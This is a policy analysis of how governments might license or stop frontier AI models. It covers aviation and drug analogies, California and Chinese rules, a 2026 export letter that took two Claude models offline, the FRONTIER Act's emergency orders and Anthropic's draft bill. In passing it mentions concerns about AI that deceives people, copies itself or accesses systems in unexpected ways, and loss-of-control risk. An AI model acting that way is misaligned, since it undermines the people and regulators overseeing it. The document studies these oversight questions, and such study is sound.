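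*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the industry to slow down. He has also called for an approval process like the one in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certifies an aircraft's design, and the manufacturer needs further approval for any major change to it. Each aircraft then needs its own certificate before it can fly. For AI, the design certificate could cover a model, and the second certificate could cover a particular product built on it, with its own users and safeguards.

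Aviation also shows how prior approval can fail. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's staff. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the plane's flight-control software. After two crashes, the FAA grounded the plane for 20 months. An AI regulator would depend even more on what companies told it, because the field is newer and the companies employ most of the experts.

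### California's bills of December 7

California legislators introduced several AI bills on the first day of their new session. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes two that state Attorney General Rob Bonta is sponsoring.

AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would strengthen SB 53. Developers would have to assess and address severe threats, including recursive self-improvement, before using a model internally or releasing it. The state would assign evaluators to large developers, and its Office of Emergency Services could suspend a model's training, use or release. The bill would also lower the compute threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *RTFB*). Developers could still proceed without waiting for approval, so AB 1 would not create a licence.

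SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would regulate the pace of research. Developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute between research, serving customers and reducing risk, and outsiders would verify the figures. The Office of Emergency Services could then limit the compute used for frontier research, require a minimum share for reducing risk, and delay the internal use of models that automate AI research. Mowshowitz says it could even limit how capable models become.

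SB 27 would work more like a fishing quota than like drug approval. Officials wouldn't have to decide whether a particular model was safe, which avoids many of the testing problems. But a quota set as a share of compute would do little to limit research at a growing company. If the state capped research at half of a developer's compute, a developer with 100 units could use 50 for research. If it built more data centres and reached 300 units, it could use 150. An absolute cap would prevent this, but officials would then have to decide how much research was safe.

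Mowshowitz supports both bills but says he would not have endorsed one like SB 27 a year ago, for fear that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. He also reports that one OpenAI employee who liked AB 1 had mixed feelings about SB 27 because of its caps on compute shares.

| Proposal | What officials would control | Who would check | How far it is a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Release | Independent verifiers | Fully: no release without approval |
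| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Internal use, release and possibly the pace of improvement | Government evaluators inside companies | Nearly: officials can block a model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Dangerous models | Independent verifiers | Partly: officials can block a model, but there are no binding standards |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | All "advanced" development | A new federal department | A pause, then model reviews, with a permanent ban on superintelligence |
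| California AB 1 | Training, use or release in an emergency | State-assigned evaluators | Not a licence: the state can issue stop orders |
| California SB 27 | Compute for research, and internal use of models that automate it | Independent verifiers of compute reports | Not a licence: the state can set quotas and delays |

### China's filing system

China already requires approval before some AI services are released. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this includes most chatbots. Officials call this a filing, but it works like a licence because the company cannot lawfully launch the service until the Cyberspace Administration of China accepts the filing.

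The company first tests its own service and sends the results to the provincial office, along with information about its training data and the words it blocks. Officials test the model with their own questions, and the national office makes the final decision. A company that only builds an application on someone else's approved model can usually complete a simpler local registration.

A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee lists 31 risks to test for, in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of people's rights, and inaccuracy in sensitive services such as medical advice. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It must test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of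 a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a sample it should answer.

By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the filing, up from 302 three months earlier, and the authorities have added more since. Chinese developers have also produced some of the world's best open-weight models. A state can therefore review hundreds of AI services before release without halting its industry.

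The system does much less about catastrophic capabilities. The 2024 document urges caution about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help make biological weapons, but sets no test for any of these. The pass marks would also be far too low for such dangers. A chatbot can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, which may be tolerable for rude or inaccurate content but not for instructions that help someone make a pathogen.

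The rules also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover training or internal use. China's experience is good evidence that officials can run an approval process quickly when they are checking what a chatbot says, but it offers little evidence about whether they could assess as quickly what a determined attacker could do with a model.

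### Why approval works for drugs

The FDA approves a drug as a particular molecule, which stays the same from the first trial to the last prescription. Researchers can combine results from thousands of patients because they all took the same thing.

Regulators also know most of the ways a drug can hurt people. Many drugs strain the liver, for instance, and doctors have long been able to measure the damage. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the FDA can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. That estimate is useful because future patients will mostly resemble the ones in the trial, and none of them will be trying to make the drug fail.

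Drugs are also hard to develop in secret. Companies register their trials, hospitals run them, and outside statisticians help analyse them. A company that sold an unapproved drug would struggle to find doctors to prescribe it or insurers to pay for it. Carpenter and Ezell think approval may work best in an industry with few enough firms for officials to watch.

Drug companies also have good reason to be honest with the FDA, because they make most of their profit from their newest products and will need its approval again. The same would probably be true of AI developers, since a frontier developer releases several models a year and a regulator that distrusted it could slow down each release.

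### Which conditions AI lacks

Developers and customers keep changing AI models and the tools around them, so a regulator would have to decide which changes need a new application and whether test results for one version still apply to the next. The European Commission's rule for modified models, which sets a threshold at one-third of the original model's training compute, is easy to apply but would not cover a change that used little compute to remove the safeguards.

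Developing AI is also riskier than developing drugs. A drug that fails its trials is shelved and is unlikely to hurt anyone. An unreleased model can still cause damage if it is stolen or during a test, so requiring a licence only for release would leave more danger uncovered than it does for drugs.

The hardest condition to meet is knowing the harms. People can identify some dangers without being able to estimate their probability, and they may not have thought of others at all. AI safety tests can miss dangers that testers haven't imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare these tests to the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices, so institutions passed and then got into trouble.

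Officials would also need to see far more of what happens inside AI companies. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and banks give them detailed figures every quarter. Nothing comparable exists for AI developers, who have commercial reasons to keep their methods private.

Some conditions for broad licensing look more favourable. There are only a few frontier developers, and training a very large model takes so much computing power that data-centre operators could notice and report it. Falling compute requirements will weaken that check, and a developer could move to a country with looser rules. Carpenter and Ezell note that drug regulation did not produce the race to the bottom that many people would expect. Europe's standards were once weaker than those of the United States but moved towards them.

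Carpenter and Ezell concluded in 2024 that the two biggest obstacles are enforcing the rules and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. Indicators have since improved for cyber offence, where repeated runs on simulated networks produce data fairly close to the kind that drug regulators use. They are still weaker for biology and weakest for loss of control, so a licence would rest on much firmer evidence for some capabilities than for others.

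### How drug approval developed

American drug regulation developed into full licensing in stages. A 1906 law let the government inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but companies did not need permission to sell them. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to submit safety evidence before selling a new drug. If the FDA did not object within a set period, usually 60 days, the company could go ahead. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, Congress required companies to prove that a new drug worked and to wait for the FDA to approve it.

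Carpenter and Ezell think AI regulation could develop much as drug regulation did, with officials learning what to measure from reporting rules and early tests. They recognise that this plan has a weakness, because drug regulators learned partly from disasters, and the worst AI disasters might be impossible to recover from.

Legislators could shorten the process by placing officials inside the companies before giving those officials a veto. The evaluators in AB 1 would see how developers test their models, which results worry them and how often a finished model changes. If California later required approval, it would already have people who had watched dozens of models go through testing. The FDA had no such people for drugs in 1938.

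## How can a government stop one model without licensing them all?

A government can give officials the power to act against a single model without requiring every other developer to get permission. The Trump administration used export law this way in June 2026 because Congress had passed no statute for the purpose. Legislators and Anthropic have since drafted procedures to replace this improvised power. Their proposals differ on who decides, how quickly they can act, and how strong the evidence must be.

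### The June order and the export letter

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary system for "covered frontier models". A developer can ask the government whether an unfinished model crosses the classified cyber threshold set by the National Security Agency (NSA). If it does, the developer can give officials up to 30 days of early access and help choose the trusted partners who receive the model next.

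The order gives officials no power to stop a release. Its clause disclaiming mandatory licensing applies to only one section and does not affect powers under other laws. Another clause prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Anthropic received the department's letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, shortly after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Fortune, 2026). An online service can't easily check every user's nationality, and by midnight Anthropic had disabled both models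 for everyone, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank critical of the decision.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the document as an "is-informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce had used such letters before, for example in 2022 to restrict Nvidia's sales of advanced chips to China. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described applying export law to the mere use of a model as unprecedented.

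Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the letter at the time. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Lutnick relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies.

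Rozenshtein considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Export law already treats giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export, which explains how the letter could cover an engineer in San Francisco. It is less clear that using a chatbot counts, because the user receives answers rather than the model's weights.

To get around this problem, Rozenshtein suggested that a model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, this argument probably does not justify the letter, because Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not specify which controlled items their answers could help someone develop. Most of those answers also did not exist yet, and Commerce's export bureau had previously held that potential access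 is not a release.

About two weeks later, Commerce partly eased the block on Mythos. Tech Policy Press reports that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to share the technology with named organisations, their foreign employees, or its own foreign staff. By July 17, S&P Global (2026) was describing the controls as temporary. Fable 5 was back in public use by August, when Anthropic loosened its biology filters.

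### What the White House has asked for since

OpenAI was the next company to change a release. On June 26, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners instead of launching it publicly as planned. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI as saying it had discussed the model with the government and was starting with a limited preview "at their request." The company had also told officials who the partners were. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

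The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know its thresholds, which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. Only a handful of companies had attended the officials' briefing on the framework. Smaller developers feared that rules shaped this way would favour the largest companies and their closed models. In September, a coalition asked the White House to release the framework so that Congress could use it in writing legislation (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

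On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on voluntary safety measures. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to check whether those controls worked, and a board committee to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord left open the possibility of making these steps law later.

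The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force or "SI Force". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
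- By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Such access describes the summer's break-ins fairly well. But the commitments remain voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish, so a company could hire an auditor on December 31 and release its next model before the auditor had examined anything.

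### Whether this is licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration has created a licensing system without admitting it, through a combination of steps that don't individually amount to licensing. Officials decide what standard a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public may have it. Companies cooperate because they saw what happened to Anthropic.

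The administration, by contrast, promises in its June order to work with companies and rejects "overly burdensome regulation", and Trump describes the later accord as self-policing. The export controls came from a separate legal power. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export bureau, acknowledged to a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision, but said the law did not require them to, S&P Global reported.

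"Licensing" is literally correct for Fable and Mythos in June, since Lutnick required a licence. The word fits GPT-5.6 less well, because OpenAI broke no rule by planning an open launch and could legally have refused the request. Refusing would still have been risky two weeks after the government had forced a rival's newest products offline. The critics are right about the pressure, but one delayed launch does not show that every developer now needs approval.

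An informal system lacks some protections that a licensing law would normally provide, such as published standards, a deadline for officials and a way to appeal. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could secretly favour one company or punish another. It points to the Defense Department's separate dispute with Anthropic, which the administration had tried to label a "supply chain risk". It also imagines officials giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other.

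The think tank accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to authorise temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. The FRONTIER Act would provide the disclosure and court review.

### Verifiers who watch for danger

The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give independent verifiers much of the responsibility for noticing danger. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these private organisations, but not the models they check.

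An applicant for a verifier's license would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and explain which tests it would use, how it would keep them current, and how it would check that developers fixed problems. The largest developers would each have to hire a licensed verifier and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The verifier would report at least every six months on the developer's safety practices, including the risks from models that the developer used only internally.

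Corrections based on the regular reports could be slow. After receiving a report, a developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven days to judge whether the plan was adequate. The verifier would also have to issue a supplemental report within seven days of concluding that new evidence undermined an earlier favourable finding.

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, but could not stop the model on its own. The Secretary could also act without a referral, including on models from developers not large enough to need a verifier.

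The bill gives verifiers conflicting incentives. Developers would choose which verifier to hire, so one that raised frequent alarms might lose business. But a verifier could also lose its licence for letting a danger through, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. Victims of a disaster could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The threat of losing the licence would therefore have to be the main thing keeping verifiers strict, and the Under Secretary would need enough expert staff to make that threat believable.

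Verifiers would also arrive late. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have up to a year to hire a verifier once the first suitable one was licensed. Developers could therefore go without a verifier for about 18 months, plus the time it took to approve the first one. The emergency power has no such waiting period, so at first the Secretary would have to find dangerous models through government tests, incident reports or tips.

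### How an emergency order would work

The Secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is itself a foreseeable and material risk of severe harm, so on a literal reading the risk must be present, even if the harm is not close. A model that could help someone attack hospitals next year might present that risk today. A court might read "imminent" more strictly, but Congress could settle the matter by stating how soon the harm must be likely.

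The bill allows two kinds of order. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination and takes effect as soon as officials serve it on the developer. The Secretary must normally give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem first, but can skip that step if the danger is too urgent. The order lasts at most 45 days.

A final order requires a written finding that states its factual basis. If Commerce has published relevant testing methods, officials must apply them and include the results. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times by making a new finding based on current facts.

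The Secretary could order restrictions on particular users or uses, or allow access only with specified safeguards, without shutting down the whole model. Lutnick's June letter was much cruder because it divided users by nationality. Under it, a foreign hospital's security team lost access to Fable, while an American criminal would have kept access if Anthropic had been able to identify users' nationalities.

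The order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted together with them. Someone with no connection to them who had already downloaded an open model could keep using it.

A developer could request a hearing within 10 days of receiving a provisional order. The Secretary would then have 30 days to hold the hearing and decide, and would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. The bill doesn't define "adequate". The Secretary could choose the hearing officer, so the department would be reviewing its own order.

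Developers could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court would have to set a schedule within 10 days, but the order would stay in force unless the judge suspended it. The judge could overturn the order if it was unlawful, "arbitrary, capricious" or an abuse of discretion. In practice, the judge would check whether officials considered the important evidence and explained their decision reasonably, and might uphold the order even if he or she would have decided differently.

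Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional claims. A Secretary could therefore block a launch for 45 days and let the order expire without having to defend it to a judge. The bill bars a second provisional order on the same facts, but a rival could take the developer's customers during those 45 days. The Secretary would have to send Congress a copy of each order within three days, although the bill requires publication only of final orders.

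An order renewed once in full could also outlast its usefulness, since 45 days plus two 90-day periods is 225 days, or more than seven months. The best open models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability, so by then criminals might have an open model of similar ability that nobody could switch off. Stopping one model mainly gives defenders time to fix their systems.

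### Whether it would have prevented the June letter

The July bill would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If officials restricted a model on those grounds in any other way, courts could not enforce the restriction and the developer could sue. Rep. Trahan's office highlights this limit in its summary of the bill. The sponsors seem to have had the June episode in mind.

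The protection depends on the government's reason for acting, which leaves two gaps. Officials may not give a specific reason. R Street reports that, according to Anthropic, Lutnick's letter gave no specific national security rationale. Officials could also claim that they were concerned about foreign access to sensitive technology rather than catastrophic risk, and a court would then have to decide what their real reason was.

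The other gap is the compute threshold. Both the emergency power and the protection apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer. If Fable 5 also used fewer, the bill would not have let the Secretary issue an emergency order against it or protected it from the export letter.

Representative Trahan's later revision keeps the verifiers and the blocking power, according to Hashim and colleagues. The deadlines and court procedures above come from the July bill.

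### Anthropic's leaked draft

Anthropic has supported some government power to block models. In a June statement, it called for a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026). In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes how the bill would work.

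Under the draft, the Commerce Department would need a federal court order to stop a model. It would have to make its own detailed case that the model posed a risk, separate from anything an outside evaluator had found. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. But under the FRONTIER Act, a judge would uphold a reasonable decision by the Secretary even if the evidence could also support the opposite decision.

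Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". A developer would have little reason to pay for a tougher audit if an easier one met the same legal requirement.

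Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft tells the judge to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public, but does not mention the harm the public might suffer if the model stayed available. Commerce would still tell the judge about the danger, so the omission would not make orders impossible. But it would give developers a useful argument in a close case.

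Like the July FRONTIER Act, the draft would also override state frontier AI laws. It would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this could make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is now. Nat Purser of AVERI argued that a law overriding state protections should at least let federal rules develop over time.

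Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, failures to contain a model, and automated AI research. He attributes its weaknesses to Anthropic's experience with the administration. His explanation is believable, and Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved after losing two products in one evening. But the draft protects developers from a hostile Secretary by making it hard for any Secretary to act quickly, even with good evidence.

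Anthropic has partly conceded the point. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the language on overriding state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the other problems.

Representative Ted Lieu's emergency-shutdown bill (the AI Kill Switch Act) and the September Senate draft would give the federal government more direct power over individual models than Anthropic's draft would.

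### One disputed model under three procedures

Suppose a very large developer plans to release a model called Kestrel in five days. Training it took 3 × 10^26 operations. In tests with its safeguards switched off, Kestrel took over a simulated company network in 8 of 10 attempts when nobody was defending the network, but only 1 of 10 when security analysts were watching.

The developer's outside evaluator concludes that criminals could use Kestrel to attack several hospital groups at once and cause more than $1 billion in damage. The developer replies that real networks have defenders and that its safeguards block most harmful requests. Neither side can prove its case because, with only ten attempts against the analysts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

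Under existing federal powers, the NSA director could designate Kestrel a covered frontier model, but that would not stop its release. Officials could ask for a limited preview, as they did with GPT-5.6. If the developer refused, the Commerce Secretary could send an export letter that afternoon. Fable and Mythos went offline less than seven hours after Anthropic received its letter. The developer could sue, but export law exempts such decisions from the usual statute for reviewing agency actions, so the company would mainly have to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

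If the evaluator is a licensed verifier and reaches its conclusion on day 0, the July FRONTIER Act requires it to refer the case by day 3. If the Secretary considers the risk imminent and too urgent for advance notice, officials can serve a provisional order the same day, two days before the release. The order could allow Kestrel to launch but restrict its cyber functions to vetted defenders.

The developer then has until day 13 to request a hearing. If it waits until then, the Secretary has until day 43 to decide, and the provisional order expires on day 48 at the latest. A final order issued on day 48 would last until day 138 unless the Secretary renewed it. The developer could reach court sooner by requesting the hearing immediately, but only if the Secretary also decided quickly and issued a final order.

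Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to go to court first. If it filed on day 3 and the judge took three weeks, the decision would come on day 24, after Kestrel had been on sale for 19 days. A judge might act faster in an obvious emergency, but this case depends on disputed tests that the judge would have to assess afresh.

| | Export letter | FRONTIER Act, July bill | Anthropic's draft |
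|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop Kestrel | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| How soon | The same day | The same day, if the danger is too urgent for notice | When the judge rules; day 24 in this example |
| Evidence needed first | No published finding | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | Enough to persuade the judge |
| When a court can step in | If the developer sues, on limited grounds | After a final order, or earlier on constitutional claims | Before any stop |

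The outcome could depend on how much the court defers to the Secretary. Suppose an attack would cause $3 billion in damage, and restricting Kestrel for 45 days would cost the developer and its customers $50 million. The restriction is worth its cost if it prevents an attack that had more than a 1.7 percent chance of happening in that time ($50 million ÷ $3 billion). The Secretary estimates the chance at 4 percent, which makes the expected damage $120 million, more than the restriction would cost. A judge who heard the same experts might estimate 1 percent, which makes it $30 million, less than the restriction would cost.

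That judge would probably uphold a final order under the FRONTIER Act if the Secretary had reasonably explained the 4 percent estimate. Under Anthropic's draft, the judge would use the 1 percent estimate and refuse to block Kestrel. Nobody can yet estimate such chances precisely, so the choice of procedure may matter more than another round of tests.

For a case like Kestrel's, the FRONTIER Act is the better starting point, because a mistaken order would cost the developer weeks of sales, while a mistaken release could close hospitals. Its main weakness is the long wait for a judge. Congress could keep the immediate provisional order but let the developer challenge it in court within, say, 14 days. It could also tell the judge to weigh the harm from stopping the model against the harm from leaving it available. The Secretary could still act before Kestrel's release, but would have to defend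 the decision while a reversal could still help the developer.

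## Do narrow definitions or broad licences work better?

Even if officials can stop a single model, as in the Kestrel example, they must still decide which models to examine beforehand. They could examine only models with listed dangers, or make a whole class wait for permission. Narrow definitions usually cost less and leave less room for favouritism, while licences are better at catching dangers that nobody listed. The choice depends heavily on how bad the worst disaster could be.

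### Who wants what

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects pre-approval to lead to political interference, legal uncertainty and regulators who serve the companies they regulate. But it considers the White House's informal system of mid-2026 worse than formal licensing, and wants Congress to pass a law that applies only to significant risks. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, a May 2026 article for the Center for Data Innovation, Castro instead proposes giving more money to CAISI, the federal testing body, and leaving release decisions to companies.

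On the other side, *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, a Brookings Institution commentary by Beier and MacCarthy (2026), calls for every frontier model to need a licence. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants mandatory federal standards, tests before release, and a defined procedure for banning or pausing models. It points out that the three leading developers have each walked back or worked around their own safety commitments in the past two years. The group does not call its plan licensing, but the effect might be similar if developers could not lawfully release untested models.

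Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and was about to join OpenAI in June 2026, accepts that the government will be involved but treats formal licensing as a choice. In *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response*, a podcast episode from May, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026) discussed whether FDA-style licensing was inevitable. A month later, in *Leviathan Waking*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball argued that something like it had already arrived, because in practice developers "do need an explicit green light from the government now". Rather than an FDA for AI, he wants Congress to pass a law that restrains officials as well as companies, with private auditors doing much of the checking.

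### When a review is worth the delay

A simple rule shows what the two sides disagree about. Let *p* be the chance that a model causes a catastrophe if nobody reviews it, and *H* the harm in dollars. Let *r* be the share of the risk that a review removes, and *D* the cost of the delay, including lost sales, lost benefits to users and the review itself. The review prevents expected harm of p × r × H, so it pays when:

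p > D ÷ (r × H)

The table assumes that the delay costs $50 million and that the review removes half the risk.

| Harm from a catastrophe | Review pays if its probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10% |
| $10 billion | 1% |
| $100 billion | 0.1% |
| $1 trillion | 0.01% |

Two people can agree that a model has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and still disagree about licensing, because they imagine different catastrophes. A review that costs $50 million and halves that chance would prevent $5 million of expected harm if the catastrophe were a $1 billion attack on hospitals, but $500 million if it were a $100 billion epidemic. More tests of the model would not settle their argument, because they disagree about how far a pathogen would spread and how well society would cope.

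This helps explain the public debate. Castro writes mainly about cyberattacks, which he thinks better security can reduce. Anthropic's Dario Amodei supports a power to block models and expects that serious biological and autonomy risks could soon follow the cyber risks, according to The Decoder.

People also disagree about *D*. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay in Out of Control, a newsletter critical of licensing, argues that delaying a frontier model could slow progress across the whole economy. It compares this to the FDA's approval of the first beta blocker in 1968, three years after Europe, and cites estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. Officials get the blame when a product they approved hurts people, but rarely when people die waiting for one. If a delay costs $5 billion instead of $50 million, a $100 billion catastrophe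 has to be at least 10 percent likely for review to be worthwhile.

The length of the review therefore matters. Ball writes in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that developers recover much of a frontier model's training cost in the first few months after release. Out of Control estimates that models are often released and replaced in 10 to 15 months. A 30-day review would use up 7 to 10 percent of that time. A ten-month review, the FDA's usual target for a standard new drug application, would use up most or all of it.

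The rule leaves out some things a legislature might care about. It treats a trillion-dollar disaster as exactly a thousand times worse than a billion-dollar one, though a society might never recover from the larger one. It also depends on a very uncertain estimate of *p*, as in the Kestrel example.

### Dangers missed and harmless models delayed

A narrow definition leaves out dangers that legislators did not foresee or chose to exclude. California's SB 53, for instance, does not cover a ransomware attack on a hospital if people supervise the attack, however many patients die. A licensing agency could refuse to license a model that enabled such attacks, without waiting for the legislature to expand the definition.

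Reviewers mainly find what they test for, so a licence does not guarantee that anyone will spot a new danger. Still, an evaluator who spends a month with a model might notice behaviour that no law describes. Under a narrow law, perhaps nobody outside the company would look. But a licence also has to define the models it covers, and a threshold of 10^26 training operations would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026.

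The Cato Institute prefers to base decisions on specific risks rather than on computing power or a general impression of a model's capacity. Even Beier and MacCarthy, who favour licensing, call compute thresholds arbitrary. If 27 of the 30 models that developers release in a year pose little danger, a licensing requirement delays all 27 to catch the other three.

A narrow definition delays fewer harmless models than a broad licence, but officials first have to test models to find out which ones meet it. If only three of 30 models are dangerous, officials may still have to test all 30, so a narrow definition will save less work than people might expect from its short list of dangers.

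### Updating the rules and knowing where you stand

A licensing agency can respond to a new danger in the next application it reads, whereas a definition in a statute stays the same until the legislature amends it. But a fair agency also has to publish its criteria, and federal rulemaking is slow. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a legal analysis of how the United States could restrict dangerous AI, count up to 90 days for each of two White House reviews and 30 to 180 days for public comments. With a 60-day comment period, this adds up to 240 days, not counting drafting. In 240 days, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of about 3.2 at the sixfold yearly rate. Official approval to collect the same information from ten or more companies can take another 208 days.

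Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from these steps. Agencies can already skip public comments for "good cause", and a 2012 government survey found that they issued about a third of rules without advance notice. But courts interpret this exception narrowly. One judge blocked the federal mask mandate on public transport partly because officials had used the exception improperly.

With a precise definition, a developer also knows its legal position before it spends money on training. A licence provides certainty later, because the developer can show that officials approved the model. The informal system of mid-2026 provided neither kind of certainty. In late June, Ball wrote that even the administration did not seem to know what would make it comfortable with a broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

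He compares AI companies to the cryptocurrency industry, much of which came to prefer clear regulation to unpredictable enforcement. Out of Control's *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* also asks Congress for "clear standards and transparent procedures", although the newsletter opposes licensing. Certainty is therefore a good reason to pass either kind of statute. It is a reason to prefer a narrow definition only if the wording is precise, and terms such as "expert-level" or "sophisticated" leave developers unsure what the law covers.

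### Expertise, large firms and politics

Both approaches need people who can test models, but broad licensing needs more. Under the assumptions in the earlier staffing example, reviewing 30 models a year takes 75 evaluators. If a narrow definition cut the number of full reviews to five, 13 evaluators would be enough, plus whoever ran the initial tests.

The US government may struggle to find even those. Ball knew of nobody in the administration with experience at a frontier AI company. The administration had hired someone from the industry to run CAISI but fired him within days. Ball would rely on private auditors, who can pay more and buy computing power faster than the government can. Americans for Responsible Innovation insists that the government keep the power to act when private assessors fail.

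*Out of Control* objects that licensing helps large firms, because "paperwork favors the powerful". A $5 million application would cost a company with $50 million in revenue 10 percent of its sales, but 0.05 percent for one with $10 billion. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to protect its own dominance.

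Legislators can exempt small developers, but they then risk missing a dangerous model from one of them. A narrow definition can still be expensive for small developers, because a start-up whose model might help someone make a pathogen would need costly biology tests to find out whether it does.

Opponents of licensing also fear that politicians would use it to punish companies they dislike. Castro points to Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which would have gone very differently if officials could easily have held up all the company's new models. The Cato Institute thinks the risk of retaliation is especially high for AI because people use it to produce political and other expression.

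Supporters of licensing can reply that the Trump administration took Anthropic's models offline without any licensing law. The Cato Institute complains that officials relied on verbal evidence and published no expert assessment. Ball points out that the FDA has to explain a refusal in writing, and that the company can appeal within the agency and then in court. Amodei, quoted by Rozenshtein, wants similar protection "against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

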